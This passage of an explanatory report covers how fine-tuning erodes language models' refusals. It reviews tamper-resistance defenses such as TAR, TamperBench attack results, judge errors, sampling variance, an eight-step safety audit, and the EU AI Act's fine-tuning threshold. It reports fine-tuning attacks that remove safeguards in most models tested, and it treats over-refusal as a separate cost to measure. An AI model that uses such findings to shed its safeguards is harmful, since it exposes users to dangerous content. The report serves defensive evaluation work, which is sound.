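Qi and colleagues also found that in the setups TAR resisted, the first few training steps produced extremely large gradients, which probably damaged the model before it could learn anything. TAR's protection may therefore depend partly on unstable training, and it failed when training stayed stable. The model trained with the later version of TAR also handled harmless biology questions badly and answered some harmful requests that the original Llama model would have refused.

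Qi and colleagues conclude that developers should state exactly which changes a defense can withstand, though they do not consider such defenses useless. They compare this to a burglary safe's rating, which may certify only that the safe resists common tools for 15 minutes. They quote TAR's developers as claiming resistance to up to 5,000 training steps, but the current version of the TAR paper claims resistance to only hundreds.

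*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead tries to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the pretraining data. This could limit what a model can reveal after its refusals weaken, but it would not preserve the refusals themselves.

### Tests across many models and defenses

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that leading developers of open models rigorously tested how their models behave without safeguards. Outside researchers have therefore built shared tests. In one of these, TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including five with extra defenses. Under the worst settings tested, every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 while keeping most of its general ability.

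They also applied seven defenses to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score after attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but did not help the other two models. Booster changed the average by no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Targeted Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from 38–46% to below 10%, and their average harmfulness score after attacks was still at least 0.70.

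These tests are designed to find the worst outcome, so they can understate how much a defense helps an ordinary developer. In the runs on harmless data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 without a defense and 0.26 with CRL, which trains the model to keep its internal states on harmful requests distinct.

Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. This is closer to what might happen if a developer overlooked a few harmful examples. After they tuned Booster's settings against this kind of attack, Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but Llama-3-8B's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Every model with a tuned defense still scored at least 0.82 against the full-strength version of the attack.

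## How to test a model's safety against changes in training

A developer can misjudge a fine-tuned model's safety even with good test requests. The judge that grades the model's answers may misread them, or the same training settings may often produce less safe models than the one tested. Most studies of these problems used open models with 1 to 14 billion weights. European guidance on fine-tuning helps little with accidental damage, because its main threshold is millions of times higher than the amount of training that removed most of one model's refusals.

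### Broken answers that look harmful

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune four chat models on five harmless data sets: Alpaca, GSM8K, BoolQ, ARC (multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren) and Science10k (science questions with written reasoning). After each of five epochs, they gave the models 1,840 harmful prompts and used another model, Llama Guard 3, to label the answers as safe or unsafe.

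The table shows the share of answers that Llama Guard labeled unsafe. For each data set, it reports results for the model version with the highest task accuracy, which a developer would be most likely to deploy.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| GSM8K | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science10k | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
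| BoolQ | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| ARC | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |

The high rates for the two Qwen models after ARC are probably misleading. Every training answer in ARC is a single letter, and models trained on it began to answer harmful requests with single letters too. Llama Guard labeled many of these replies unsafe. When a Llama model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE" to a request for a guide to destroying evidence of a murder, Llama Guard wrongly labeled that reply unsafe too.

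Counting every broken answer as safe would also be a mistake. A one-word answer can be harmful, as when Guan and colleagues' models named an addictive drug. Even a single letter can be harmful if it stands for a dangerous option listed in the request. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore suggest rewriting harmful requests in the format of the fine-tuning task, so that a model trained on multiple-choice questions is tested on harmful multiple-choice questions.

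They also recommend measuring the perplexity of the answers, which is high when another language model predicts the text poorly. For Qwen3-4B, versions whose answers had higher perplexity tended to get higher harmfulness scores, which suggests that Llama Guard was wrongly scoring incoherent answers as harmful. But a fluent answer to the wrong question can have low perplexity, so someone should also read a sample of the answers.

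### How a judge's errors distort a comparison

Suppose a judge correctly flags a share $s$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones. If the true rate of harmful answers is $p$, the measured rate is

$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

If 2% of a model's answers are harmful ($p$), and the judge flags 90% of harmful answers ($s$) and 5% of harmless ones ($f$), the measured rate of harmful answers is 6.7%. If fine-tuning makes the answers so strange that $f$ rises to 15%, the measured rate becomes 16.5%, although the model gives no more harmful answers than before. A judge with constant error rates would distort both measurements in the same way, so the larger danger is that fine-tuning changes those rates.

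As an easy check, *Lost in Refusal* recommends having the same judge score a model's answers to harmless prompts before and after training. If the judge flags more answers afterward, either the judge has become less reliable or the model has started to give harmful answers to harmless prompts. The paper also recommends having a native speaker read a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them.

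Human labels also allow a correction. Solving the formula for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, $(16.5\% - 15\%)/(90\% - 15\%)$ equals 2%, the true rate. The developer has to estimate $s$ and $f$ separately for each model, because values measured on the original model's answers may not hold after fine-tuning.

### The choice of judge and requests

Judges can disagree even about coherent answers. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, had two language models label about 35,000 answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as refusals, partial compliance or full compliance. The two judges gave the same label to 89.1% of the answers, but Larsen's counts imply that the rate of harmful compliance differed greatly from one judge to the other.

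| Answers counted as harmful | Llama-3.1-70B as judge | Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance only | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Full or partial compliance | 13.0% | 19.6% |

The answers were the same in all four cases. A developer who changed both the judge and the rule between two tests could see the measured rate of harmful compliance more than triple in a model that had not changed. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) likewise warns that rates from different judges are not interchangeable.

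Different judges can also give conflicting results about whether a model is getting safer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a second judge, from SORRY-Bench, which checks whether an answer fulfills the request. For Llama-3.2-1B, the share of answers that Llama Guard labeled unsafe often fell between the first and fifth epochs, while the share that fulfilled the request rose overall. Both results could be correct, since a model can answer more requests while giving less dangerous content. Small models also give more incoherent answers, which either judge could mislabel.

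The result of a safety test also depends on which requests it uses. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gave far fewer unsafe answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more on a set of clearly harmful BeaverTails prompts. *SafeTune* uses several benchmarks because a single one is an unreliable summary of safety.

Testing at a different point in training can also change the conclusion. In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell. Both 8B models ended near their starting levels, Llama-3.2-1B ended higher, and Qwen3-4B ended lower. Accuracy was generally highest after the last epoch, so a developer who stopped early to protect refusals could have ended up with a less accurate and less safe model. The researchers do not know why safety recovered, and the ARC and BoolQ results are too unreliable to show much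 about the trend.

### Answers that change when the model tries again

Chat models usually choose each token partly at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model always chooses the most likely token. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four aligned models with 7 to 12 billion weights and collected 20 answers to each request, five at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, the answers to 18% to 28% of the requests did not all receive the same label.

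Larsen also compared the five answers at each temperature. At temperature 1, the label changed for 13% to 24% of requests. At temperature 0, it still changed for 5% to 12%, probably because of slight randomness in GPU arithmetic. The judge also added some noise. Qwen2.5-7B gave five identical answers to 154 of the requests at temperature 0, but the judge labeled those answers inconsistently for 9 of the 154.

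Much of the instability came from requests about copyrighted material. In Llama-3.1-8B, 89% of these 112 requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. The model also complied with copyright requests unusually often, so a developer who cares mainly about physical danger should report copyright results separately.

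Larsen recommends collecting at least three answers per request unless the model runs at temperature 0. This is good advice for finding out how a model usually responds to a particular request. For estimating the overall rate of harmful compliance, new requests are more useful than repeated ones. With $n$ requests and $m$ answers to each, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{m}\right]$$

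where $p_i$ is the chance that the model complies with request $i$. Extra answers reduce only the second term, while extra requests reduce both. Suppose the average rate is 10%, the first term in the brackets is 0.07 and the second is $0.02/m$. One answer to each of 240 requests then gives a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points. Ten answers to each would reduce it to 3.4 points, while one answer to each of 2,400 requests would reduce it to 1.2.

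Repeated answers also help estimate the risk from a persistent user. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, someone who asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

Larsen's study used only unmodified aligned models. Requests with higher compliance rates tended to be less stable, so models whose refusals have partly weakened may give even less consistent answers. The study did not test this.

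### An audit in eight steps

A developer could combine these precautions with the evidence on training settings as follows.

1. **Measure the starting model.** Use the same requests, system prompt, temperature and judge before and after training. Sort the answers into refusals, harmful answers, safe answers and broken ones, and include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The one-letter replies show why broken answers need their own category. Over-refusal needs a separate score too, as Mistral's results after replay showed. Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so some of the safety gains in their study may have come at that cost.

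2. **Set limits before training.** Choose the lowest acceptable task score and the highest acceptable rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, recommend fixing the limit and the number of runs in advance, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results.

3. **Compare runs that have learned equally well.** Use saved versions with the same task score. Vishnubhotla and colleagues support part of this step, since they argue that researchers should choose training settings by task accuracy, as developers do. Matching the scores of different runs is a further precaution.

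4. **Change the training.** Starting from the planned settings, try half and double the learning rate, a longer run, a different order of training stages and a different objective. There is good evidence that the learning rate can matter, though not in every experiment. The evidence on objectives is mixed, and the evidence on the order of stages comes mainly from one study. A developer who releases a model for others to fine-tune should also vary the data, including general instructions, a narrow task and very short answers.

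5. **Repeat the planned run with new seeds.** The seed has had a large effect in some experiments and a small one in others, so a developer cannot assume that one run is typical.

6. **Test every language the model will serve.** *Lost in Refusal* recommends including languages that are absent from the training data. Results from multilingual fine-tuning support this step.

7. **Report every run.** Give the worst result and the spread as well as the average, and include runs that the developer discarded.

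8. **Test again after every later training stage.** The experiments on task order and on preference training show that a later stage can undo a good result. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* also found changes in safety between the training stages of OLMo 3. It tested Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off as well, and judged the reasoning separately from the final answer. A developer should test every mode that users can select.

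The evidence supports many of these steps individually, but the complete procedure is only a proposal. None of these studies tested whether it predicts safety in real use better than one careful test of the final model.

Testing every combination of four data sets, three learning rates, two objectives, three orders and 14 seeds would require 1,008 runs, which is impractical. A developer could instead change one setting at a time, running the planned settings with 14 seeds and each of five single changes with three seeds, for a total of 29 runs. In *Lost in Refusal*, training on 1,800 examples took about 78 minutes on an Apple laptop, so 29 runs would take about 38 hours before any testing. This design could miss damage that appears only when two settings change together. One more run that combines the most damaging changes would catch some of these cases.

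### How many requests to use

For a measured rate $p$ on $n$ requests, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 240 requests and a rate of 10%, this is about 3.8 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 3,460 requests.

The formula fails when a model gives no harmful answers, because the margin is then zero. The Wilson interval, which *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* used, avoids this problem. For 0 harmful answers out of 240, it runs from 0% to 1.6%. Very small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. Akram and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 50% for their best model on ten prompts, and the Wilson interval for that result runs from 24% to 76%.

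Giving the original and fine-tuned models the same requests makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the original model answers 12 of 240 harmful requests and the fine-tuned model answers 24, a rise of 5 percentage points. If the two tests had used different requests, the margin of error on that rise would be 4.7 points. With the same requests, the developer can count how often the two models respond differently. If the fine-tuned model answers 16 requests that the original refused and refuses 4 that the original answered, the margin of error falls to 3.6 points.

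Choosing the best or worst of many runs creates another error. Suppose 20 models all have a true harmful compliance rate of 10%, and a developer tests each on a different set of 240 requests. On average, the highest measured rate would be nearly 14% and the lowest about 6.5%, just by chance. The developer should therefore test the chosen model again on new requests before reporting its rate.

This problem affects comparisons of defenses. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which modifies a finished LoRA update to bring it closer to the weight changes made by the original alignment training. The next table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on Science10k.

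| Version | Task accuracy | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA, most accurate | 74.1% | 3.6% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 69.9% | 6.7% |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 67.7% | 3.3% |

SafeLoRA seems to make a model slightly safer if the developer picks its safest version, but less safe if they pick its most accurate one. The researchers chose the safest version using the same scores they report, so it is probably somewhat less safe than reported. That version was also less accurate than ordinary LoRA.

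### How many training runs to make

Testing a model on more requests gives a better estimate of that model's safety, but it cannot show how safe a model from another training run would be. If one seed in five gives an unsafe model, the chance that $N$ runs with different seeds all produce safe models is $0.8^N$. With three runs, that chance is 51%. A developer needs 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe model.

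By the same calculation, if none of $N$ runs fails, the highest plausible failure rate, at 95% confidence, is $1 - 0.05^{1/N}$.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of missing a one-in-five failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 51% |
| 5 | 45% | 33% |
| 14 | 19% | 4% |
| 22 | 13% | 0.7% |
| 59 | 5% | Practically 0 |

Choi and colleagues use a formula of this kind for their "recipe card", a short document that reports how many runs a developer made and how many missed a required score. With their least strict settings, a developer needs at least 22 runs without a failure to show with 90% confidence that at most one run in ten fails. To show with 99% confidence that at most one run in a hundred fails, the developer needs at least 459 runs without a failure.

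The experiment tested the idea on models trained to detect false answers, not on refusals. It covered 36 combinations of model and data size, with 59 runs of each. In 27 combinations the average score was above the required level, but in 15 of those, more than one run in ten fell below it. One model, RoBERTa-large, usually scored about 0.97 but failed in 12 of its 59 runs, so its average was 0.88, even though almost no run scored near that.

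Averages can hide the same problem in refusal tests. Five models that each comply with 5% of harmful requests have the same average as four models at 1% and one at 21%. However, nobody has shown that refusal usually fails in this all-or-nothing way. If the rates vary smoothly between seeds, the average and standard deviation describe them well.

A low failure rate on one data set may not carry over to another. BERT-base never failed in 59 runs on its original task, but it failed in 20 of 29 runs when Choi and colleagues used the same training method on a related task. The owner of a fine-tuning service therefore cannot assume that a test result from one customer's data holds for the next customer's.

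Repeated runs are important if a developer will retrain the model regularly, publish the settings for others or compare two training methods. A developer who trains one model, tests it thoroughly and deploys exactly that model does not need 14 runs to find out how often other seeds would have failed.

### Internal states as a cheaper warning

Vishnubhotla and colleagues call for measures of safety based on a model's internal states, because tests of its answers depend heavily on the judge and the requests. Probes are the obvious candidate, since they need no written answer and no judge. In the study of 138 fine-tuned models, the separation that probes measured just before the answer also shrank early in training, before much of the rise in harmful compliance.

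Probes are therefore promising for deciding when to run a full test, but they cannot yet replace one because the amount of separation that indicated weakened refusal varied between models. A developer would have to find the cutoff for their model by fully testing several fine-tuned versions of it, so using probes would save little work unless they planned to train it many more times.

Probes might also help with models that answer everything in one letter, since a judge cannot interpret those answers well. But training on one-letter answers changes the model's internal state just before the answer for reasons unrelated to safety, which could cause a false alarm. The refusal direction is an even less reliable warning, as the replay experiments showed.

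### What developers check and report

OpenAI's safety check for its fine-tuning service tests one finished model at a time. It can catch an unsafe model whatever random seed was used, but it does not show the customer how often the same training would fail with other seeds. Choi and colleagues point out that a fine-tuning service is well placed to measure this, because it controls the computers and keeps records of every run.

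People who publish fine-tuned models rarely report repeated runs. Choi and colleagues surveyed 300 of the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. None of their descriptions gave a failure rate, and only three reported results from more than one run. In the random part of the sample, 56% listed a fixed seed, usually 42, which is the default in a common training program. A seed helps someone repeat a run but doesn't show how other runs would turn out.

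Medical regulation comes closer to the audit described above. According to Choi and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a medical device together with a plan for future changes, such as retraining. The plan describes how the maker will change the device and what tests the new version must pass. In its guidance, the agency recommends that makers record any change that fails the tests and not put it into use, but it does not explicitly ask how often retraining fails.

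### The European threshold for fine-tuning

The EU AI Act gives duties to the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting how the model was trained. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks of the most advanced models. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model.

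If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that amount, the limit is instead fixed at a third of $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for others. A modifier that exceeds the limit usually has to document only the modification and the new data. If the original model carries systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on the additional duties for such models, including safety evaluations.

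The European Commission gives the same one-third rule in its *General FAQ* and expects most fine-tuning to fall below that threshold. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

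Fine-tuning can accidentally damage refusals far below this threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 8 billion weights would need about 700 billion tokens to reach even the lower fixed limit. Guo and colleagues removed most of the refusals of a model this size with five passes over 100 harmless examples. If each example had 500 tokens, a generous estimate for Alpaca, the model processed 250,000 tokens, and the limit is nearly 3 million times higher.

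The Commission chose the threshold because a modification that large should change a model significantly, in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. It does not claim that smaller modifications are safe. It accepts that few modifications may qualify now and says its approach may change.

Lowering the computation threshold would be a poor way to catch accidental damage, because runs that use the same amount of computation can affect refusals very differently. A rule based on measured changes in behavior would fit the evidence better, but everyone who fine-tunes a model would have to test it properly. The original provider could also fine-tune the model on common kinds of harmless data before release and publish the results. One company would then pay for tests that many others could use, although each would still need to test its own final model.

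The Act already requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. But it presumes systemic risk only when training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. A model with 8 billion weights would need more than 200 trillion tokens of training to reach that level. Small open models like those in most of these experiments therefore fall outside the evaluation requirement unless the Commission designates them individually.
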